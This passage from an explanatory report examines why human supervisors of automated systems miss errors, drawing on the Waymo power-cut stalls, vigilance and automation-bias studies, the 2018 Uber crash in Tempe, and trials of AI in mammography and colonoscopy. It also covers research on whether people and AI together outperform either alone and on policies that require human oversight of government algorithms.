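Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more, but says these include stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, so the count doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for an agent. If one in ten of the 829 cars had needed an answer at the same moment, they would have outnumbered the roughly 70 agents Waymo had on duty for its entire fleet two months later.

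The filing also explains why slow answers had such a large effect. Waymo's letter to Markey emphasises that a car usually resolves its own question, but cars that were unsure about a dark traffic light were designed to wait for an agent. Waiting is sensible for one car at one junction, but when many cars do it, they block the roads and sometimes each other. Stanford CIS, a university centre that studies technology and law, notes that agents may have to move certain cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of junctions.

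Over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

Serious harm can occur even when the share of retrievals is low. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

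Emergency services also had to queue. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports a 53-minute wait in one case. A separate phone line doesn't help much if the same event overloads both the line and the agents.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there context and reduces their requests. This is better than hiring enough agents for the worst day of the year, because one person can supply information that hundreds of cars would otherwise request separately, though a mistake in it would affect all of them.

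Companies can also put fewer cars on the road when agents are busy. Zoox says it monitors its agents' workload in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis or transfer requests to another centre if necessary. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to give its ratio of remote operators to operating cars, or to say when it would increase capacity. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, which at February's ratio would require about 470 agents on duty at all times. Waymo expects its cars to need help less often per mile, so it may need far fewer agents, but a smaller team would have less spare capacity when a whole city's traffic lights go out.

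## Why do human supervisors miss errors?

Supervisors miss errors mainly because people are bad at watching a machine that usually works. Long periods of watching also leave them less able to step in when it fails, and a more reliable machine can make both problems worse.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers of industrial plants and aircraft often see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest ones.

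Automation also takes away the practice that those tasks require. Suppose an operator who used to steer a robot arm all day now takes over twice a month, always after something has gone wrong. This takes more skill than routine steering, but the operator's timing will have slipped, so they may push the arm too far and then overcorrect. If the arm moves oddly, they can't easily tell whether it is faulty or they are out of practice.

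Knowledge also fades without use, and a supervisor needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote supervisor who has just opened a camera feed may have to decide within seconds.

Early automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, but later generations of supervisors would not have that experience. The same could happen with robotaxis, whose supervisors today mostly learned to drive in ordinary cars. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

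### Why reliability makes each error harder to catch

A supervisor who rarely sees an error has good reason to doubt their own suspicions. Suppose 90% of a machine's errors look odd to them, but so do 5% of its correct actions. If the machine gets one action in ten wrong, an odd-looking action is an error 67% of the time. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, that falls to less than 2%. Stepping in every time would then nearly always interrupt good work, so supervisors learn to let odd-looking actions go, including the few that are errors.

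Automation can also hide a growing fault. If a joint in a robot arm begins to stick, the controller may make the motor push harder to compensate, and the arm will look normal until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore says that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

After a modest improvement, more errors can get through if the supervisor pays less attention, as in the delivery robot example. A large enough improvement outweighs the loss of attention. If a robot makes only one error in 1,000 tasks, at most one gets through, even if the supervisor checks nothing.

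### Five ways to miss an error

Researchers distinguish several problems that can look the same from outside. The examples here involve someone supervising a hospital delivery robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | Attention fades during a long watch | After 30 minutes of empty corridors, they look at the screen but don't notice a trolley |
| Complacency | They check too rarely because the machine has been reliable | They answer emails and glance at the robot every few minutes |
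| Automation bias | They trust the machine's output over other evidence | The screen reads "delivered", so they dismiss a nurse who says the drug never came |
| Loss of situation awareness | They don't know what is happening around the machine | They reverse the robot without knowing that someone is behind it |
| Loss of skill | They know what to do but do it badly | They steer the robot into a door frame |

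**Vigilance.** In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for road hazards in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and found the task demanding and stressful. *Underload on the Road* notes that in vigilance tasks generally, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes.

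The size of the effect varies. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that performance fell by up to 21% after 40 minutes in a follow-up study. *Mind the road* found no overall change in reaction times, although they rose slightly during automated driving but not during manual driving. Cabrall (2016) also warns that classic vigilance experiments have little in common with the tasks used in driving studies. Attention probably fades on real roads, but simulators give a poor estimate of how much.

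**Complacency.** Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people without flying experience do three tasks at once in a flight simulation, one of which was monitoring software meant to detect engine faults. People caught 33% of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. They were much better at catching the software's failures when they had no other tasks. Complacency is therefore partly a decision about where people direct their attention, and it can begin before they get tired.

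**Automation bias.** Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task and gave half of them software that flagged events and recommended actions. The software was usually right. When it failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. The students had nothing at stake, so professionals might do better.

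**Situation awareness.** In one simulator experiment, 50 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Half of them had four seconds' warning before they had to drive, and the other half had six. The researchers tracked whether the drivers looked at places where a hazard might appear, such as a spot where a pedestrian could step out. The four-second group looked at 29% of these places, and even the six-second group looked at fewer than half (47%).

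Obvious dangers are easier to notice than ones a person has to infer. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) found that the time drivers had spent looking away made no difference to how well they detected an imminent hazard straight ahead (*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*). A driver who looks up at a stopped lorry will see it, but is less likely to work out that a child may run out from behind it.

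Bainbridge's account of skill loss is based on comparisons of experienced and inexperienced plant operators. Following the same people over time would give stronger evidence, and some studies of doctors, covered in the next section, come closer to that.

### How long a driver needs to take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time to take over was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same studies showed what made a difference:

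| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s* |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| An alert with sound instead of only a visual one | −1.41 s* |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time to do so, often because they checked their mirrors or adjusted their seat first. A fast takeover can therefore be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues warn that some of the fastest responses involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

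Nearly all of these studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a newer review of 100 articles, calculates an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But the drivers were probably trained test drivers who were already watching the road, unlike a car owner watching a film.

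Averages also hide the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24, and had 7 seconds before a collision. If their times followed the usual skewed (log-normal) distribution, about 13% would have needed more than 5 seconds, leaving less than 2 seconds to avoid the crash, and nearly 2% would have used up all 7.

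These figures measure when a driver acts, which may be before they understand the situation. Timing typically stops once they turn the wheel by 2 degrees or press the brake pedal a tenth of the way. *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) cites research showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and over 230 metres in 7 seconds.

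The fixed warning times that studies recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that these leave an average of 6 seconds after the driver has taken over, more than twice as long as the takeover itself. If a warning comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. That seems sensible, but the car would have to make the prediction before the driver responds, and detect the problem early enough to give them that time.

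### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
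|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for a second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
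| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings, and they told investigators that they often saw them.

The one-second hold was meant to prevent violent braking at false alarms. Uber expected the operator to deal with a real emergency during that second, but the car gave no alert when the hold began. Even after the hold, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, not just to make the impact less severe.

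The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Several company decisions had removed other chances to prevent the crash. Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in independent track tests the system also avoided a dummy or slowed the car a lot.

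About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cruise, a rival company, used two (Fortune, 2019). The second operator had recorded unusual events, but could also watch the road and would have made it harder for the other operator to watch television.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Even with infrequent checks, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year, so it had good reason to check more often.

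### Who is to blame?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. NTSB investigations don't assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term only partly fits Tempe, because the operator had a real chance to prevent the crash, and choosing to watch a show is different from losing concentration. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague beside her and hardly checked how she was doing.

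Suppose instead that she had been watching the road, but had grown less alert after 40 minutes and relied on the car to warn her. She would have had 0.2 seconds to respond to the alert, so blaming her would have been unfair. A company that wants to hold a supervisor responsible should first show that an ordinary trained person, with the attention people can sustain, would have had the information and time to act.

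### Do the remedies work?

Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Volvo's simulations suggest that automatic braking would have helped more in the Tempe crash than a quicker alert. For slower problems, companies have several ways to help the supervisor, but there is little evidence for most of them.

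**Attention monitoring.** After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to their manager. It would probably have exposed the phone use in Tempe well before the crash, since the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier. However, the camera can't detect whether an operator who is looking at the road is paying attention. The NTSB concluded that the cameras and the return of the second operator begin to address the problem, but it had no trial showing that operators missed fewer hazards after these changes.

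Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, which is much too long to prevent the decline seen in experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes research in which well-rested people reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes of automated driving, while those driving manually showed almost none in an hour. Swapping roles every 20 or 30 minutes would fit the evidence better. This would be easy in a control room or a car with two operators, but each newcomer would need time to catch up on the situation.

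**Planted test errors.** A company can insert fake errors to keep supervisors alert and measure how many they catch. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Bainbridge warns against making the real machine fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it. Replayed or simulated errors avoid this problem, as long as supervisors know that tests occur and nobody mistakes a real emergency for one.

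The company needs many tests to estimate a supervisor's miss rate precisely. If a supervisor misses 6 of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could be from about 12% to 54%. The tests may also make supervisors look better than they are, because people are more alert when errors are common. Even so, planted errors reveal misses that don't appear in an intervention log.

A screen that shows a machine's intended and actual actions side by side makes a mismatch easier to spot. But Bainbridge points out that people won't watch even a good display if it almost never shows a problem. The takeover studies found that sound is better at getting people's attention. Alerts that indicated where the hazard was didn't make drivers respond faster, although they might help them choose the right response.

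**Practice.** Drivers took over about a second faster the second time, a larger gain than most changes to the alert produced. But the second attempt usually came soon after the first, so this doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Someone supervising a robot arm could steer it manually for ten minutes a day. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach operators to diagnose unfamiliar problems.

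Having supervisors step in only when the machine sends a request avoids much of the vigilance problem, but it doesn't help with errors that the machine fails to detect. A supervisor who gets a request every few hours may also be slow to work out what is going on.

A request also directs the supervisor's attention to its subject. In Skitka's experiment, people with the software missed many events that it hadn't flagged, even though their instruments showed them. A remote agent who is asked whether a school bus has active signals, as in Austin, may likewise study the lights and pay less attention to the children waiting to cross. In risky situations, the machine could show a wide view and prompt the supervisor to describe what is happening before presenting a yes-or-no question. That would take a few seconds longer, which is usually acceptable when a car is stopped.

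## Does human review catch the errors of single-purpose AI tools?

Human reviewers catch some of the errors made by tools that output a score, an alert or a diagnosis, but they also accept wrong outputs and overrule correct ones. They tend to do better when they have evidence the tool lacks, and probably also when they form an opinion before seeing its output.

### More time to check, but less to go on

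A radiologist usually has more time to catch an error than someone supervising a moving robot, and can ask a colleague. But a robot's error is often visible, because a cup falls or a box won't close, while a wrong score from an AI tool looks the same as a right one. If a tool labels a mammogram (a breast X-ray) as normal and the radiologist agrees, a missed cancer may go unnoticed until the woman finds a lump a year later, and the radiologist may never hear about it.

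Some reviewers also have nothing to check the output against. A radiologist can examine the same image as the tool, but a benefits officer may see only a fraud score of 8 out of 10. The officer can accept or reject that score but can't tell whether it should have been 3. To review the score properly, the officer needs the claimant's file and enough time to read it.

### Ways to arrange the review

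| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | The person sees the tool's output while deciding | Wrong advice can sway the person |
| AI as second reader | The tool and a person judge separately, and people discuss any case that either one flags | More cases need discussion |
| Sorting by risk | The tool's score determines how many people read the case | An error with a low score gets the least scrutiny |
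| Person judges first | The tool's output appears after the person has recorded an opinion | It saves little time, and the person may still give way |
| Review of uncertain cases only | The tool decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest | Nobody sees a confident error |

Separate judgements are valuable because two readers may miss different things. Suppose a radiologist and a tool each miss 20% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cancers are missed by both. If the radiologist accepts every "normal" result from the tool, the pair still misses at least 20%. A real pair will usually miss a share somewhere in between, since faint cancers are hard for both to detect.

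### A thousand cases

Suppose a tool judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but overrules 5% of its correct outputs. In the terms used for robots, the rescue rate is 60% and the retention rate is 95%.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of all 1,000 cases | 60 | 45 | 85 |
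| Review of the 200 least certain cases | 36 | 7 | 71 |

The reviewer does 1,000 checks to remove 15 errors overall. The last row shows the result if 60 of the tool's errors are among its 200 least certain cases. Reviewing only those 200 leaves fewer errors with a fifth of the work, although the reviewer never sees the 40 errors in the cases where the tool was more confident. The reviewer might also do worse than average on the uncertain cases, because they are probably harder for people too.

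If a new version of the tool makes only 30 errors, the same reviewer catches 18 of them but wrongly changes about 49 correct outputs, so full review doubles the number of errors to about 61. At these override rates, full review reduces errors only if the tool is wrong in more than 7.7% of cases.

Some review errors are more harmful than others. A reviewer who wrongly overrules an AI tool's "normal" reading of a mammogram causes an unnecessary examination, while one who accepts a wrong "normal" reading can delay treatment for cancer. A hospital may reasonably accept many unnecessary examinations to prevent one delayed treatment.

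### What wrong advice does to a reader

The 60% in this example is optimistic for a reader who sees the tool's advice from the start. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard label for breast-imaging findings that helps determine the next step in care. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

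| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's advice was wrong. That group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

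The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. A radiologist who chose the wrong category didn't necessarily miss a cancer. The researchers chose the errors, which may have been more or less believable than those of a real tool.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested human review using a commercial tool and errors it had actually made. Ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then read them again with the tool six weeks later. Of the cancers that the tool had missed, readers detected a median of 71% without AI, but only 39% when they could see that the tool had marked nothing suspicious.

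The tool's false alarms did less damage. With AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women's scans that it had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. Readers can examine a mark and reject it, but they have no reason to look again at a scan the tool left unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers therefore want developers to prioritise reducing missed cancers. Simply adding marks would slow readers, though, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

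The study was small, with 14 missed cancers, and every reader did the AI-assisted reading second, so the order could have affected the results. Nearly half the cases contained an AI error, far more than in ordinary screening. Experiments like this measure what happens when a tool is wrong, but they can't show whether using it does more good than harm.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on overall benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a tool scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

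The final results, from January 2026, cover interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report:

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
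| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and found that it did not. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial didn't establish that the rate fell.

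The higher sensitivity may partly reflect the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Back-calculating from the published figures gives about 338 cancers found by screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. Yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 compared with 93), so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some were probably cancers that doctors could now treat earlier, which is the purpose of screening. Longer follow-up could help to distinguish these from any that would never have caused harm.

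MASAI shows that a tool and the radiologists reviewing its output can do at least as well as two radiologists, with less work. It doesn't show how many of the tool's errors the radiologists caught, because the published results compare whole screening systems. If the radiologists missed more of the cancers that the tool failed to mark, the tool helped them find more than enough extra cancers to offset those misses.

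### Judging before seeing the output

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how people and a tool correct each other. The German study, called PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram and could choose to use AI-supported viewing software. The software labelled some mammograms "normal" in the worklist. It showed nothing at first for highly suspicious ones, but if the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

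For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist read the mammograms with AI, and the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected the rest, so they weren't simply following the tool. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests, which found 204 cancers.

People also caught cancers that the tool had missed. They sent 8,032 cases it had labelled "normal" to a group discussion and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than 3 for the accepted alerts.

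Some of those 20 catches may have come from radiologists who never saw the label, because for more than half the women in this group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The label does seem to affect how radiologists read, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on "normal" cases and 30 on unlabelled ones. The label is meant to reduce the time spent on low-risk scans, but this also leaves less chance of noticing a mistake.

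Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The radiologists decided when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. The study also didn't track interval cancers, so nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD went further and hid the AI's results from the radiologists during their initial reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a high AI score sent a case to the group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. According to AuntMinnie, one radiologist plus AI was about as good as two radiologists.

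Hiding the AI's output protects only the initial reading. Reviewers can still dismiss a correct flag when they discuss the case. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that among women recalled after discussion, those flagged by AI were more likely to have cancer than those flagged by a radiologist. This may be because the group demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. If so, it may also have dismissed some real cancers.

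### Colonoscopy without the AI

A reviewer can find what a tool misses only if they can still do the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors lose this ability. Four Polish centres began routinely using AI in late 2021 to detect growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before its introduction with those done without AI afterwards.

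Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for that 6-point drop. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

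This doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients before and after were different people. They adjusted for age and sex, but other changes, such as busier clinics, could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone.

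The study ran for about six months, from September 2021 to March 2022, so it can't show whether the drop lasts. Doctors may have paid less attention without the AI's prompts, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal". A clinic could check its own doctors by switching off the AI for a random sample and tracking the detection rate in those examinations.

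The study also doesn't show that AI made care worse while it was in use. A doctor may find more adenomas with AI than they ever did alone, but when the system fails, find fewer than they did before using it.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

Having a person review a tool's output can make the tool safer and still be worse than letting the better of the two decide alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (*g*), but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23.

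The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). They illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

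Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy, barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the tool. This is a problem for human review because, as AI improves, people may increasingly be checking tools that are better at the task than they are.

The average shouldn't be applied to every workplace. Most of the experiments tested decisions in artificial settings, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

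Participants also had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), although the uncertainty range included zero.

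Berger and colleagues note that none of the experiments tested feedback directly, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The idea is still plausible, because an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing unless people learn that it was wrong. A screening clinic can't give immediate feedback on a cancer that appears a year later, but it could regularly show radiologists past cases with known outcomes, including ones where the tool was wrong.

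### Ben Green's objection

Governments often rely on human review to make the use of algorithms acceptable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law and Article 14 of its AI Act as examples. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools.

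An agency that buys an unreliable risk score can answer critics by saying that an official makes the final decision. This may distract from whether the score is accurate, whether it measures the right thing, and whether the agency should use one at all. Green gives the example of the 2016 *Loomis* case, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because they would still use their own discretion. The official can also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a tool they couldn't properly check.

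In an experiment that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, people made decisions about pretrial cases with or without a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions, so having a person make the final decision didn't remove the bias.

The best reply to online experiments such as Green and Chen's is a randomised trial with real officials. Grimon and Mills (2025) argue in *Better Together?* that such experiments may not apply to complex social policy. In their trial, teams of social workers in a US county had minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care.

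Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The score came from past records, but they also had the caller's account of what was happening now, which is independent evidence that a benefits officer with only a fraud score lacks. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances.

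Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is less certain, because the law didn't allow them to test decisions by the algorithm alone and they had to model them instead. The trial covered only one county, where about five people discussed each case. An official working alone through a long queue might do much worse. The teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, which suggests that the tool reduced a bias in human decisions, but only 4% of the children in the sample were Black.

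In a field experiment in university admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that expert reviewers' decisions didn't systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. This is reassuring about automation bias, but the result would be the same if reviewers had ignored the scores entirely. The paper notes that its findings don't show that reviewers were providing the oversight that policies assume.

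The child-protection trial disproves the general claim that officials can't use an algorithm well, but it doesn't refute Green's objection to requiring review without evidence that it works. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both for public review and approval. A trial like Grimon and Mills's could supply much of that evidence, but it can't settle whether foster-care removal is the right thing to predict, since removals also reflect the agencies' own past decisions. Social workers can disregard a misleading score for a particular family, but they can't change what the score measures, which only the agency can do.

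## When can a machine work without a supervisor?

A machine can work without a supervisor if it stays within tested conditions, detects when it has left them, can stop without putting anyone in danger, and has a long enough record to show that serious failures are rare. Even then, people are usually available to help when needed, and someone is still responsible for what the machine does.

### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

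A company that calls its machine "unsupervised" or "fully autonomous" may mean that nobody watches it continuously, that nobody can help it, or that nobody is responsible for it. For most of these machines, only the first is true.

| Machine | Does someone watch it continuously? | Who can help it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | No | Remote agents and roadside crews | Waymo |
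| Sobi, the university patrol robot | No | Supervisors it can message | The research team |
| Fenced factory arm | Usually not | A technician | The employer and the manufacturer |
| Tool that screens for eye disease | No | An eye doctor, who sees the patients it refers | The manufacturer and the clinic |

An implanted defibrillator comes closer to working without help. It has to determine within seconds, without human input, whether to shock the patient's heart. But a doctor chooses its settings and reviews its records, so people still oversee it.

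Waymo argues on its safety page that its cars are autonomous even though they sometimes request information from remote agents. This fits the ISO/SAE definitions because the car does all the driving. Passengers who see an empty driver's seat may still assume no people are involved. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT and thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about such limits.

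### What has to be in place first

The company has to define where and when the machine may work. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves this operating domain for driverless cars. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo reports that the DMV approved a larger domain for its cars on 21 November 2025, and asks the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

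The machine also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. This is easy if the boundary is a line on a map. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways by changing their routes. A rule against entering closed lanes is much harder to follow, because a car that fails to recognise the cones also fails to recognise the boundary. Waymo can add planned closures to the map in advance, but not a closure police set up after a crash. Hogan points out that even a map boundary can fail, since a police detour might direct a car onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use.

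A machine that can't continue needs a safe fallback state. For a car, stopping isn't always enough, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

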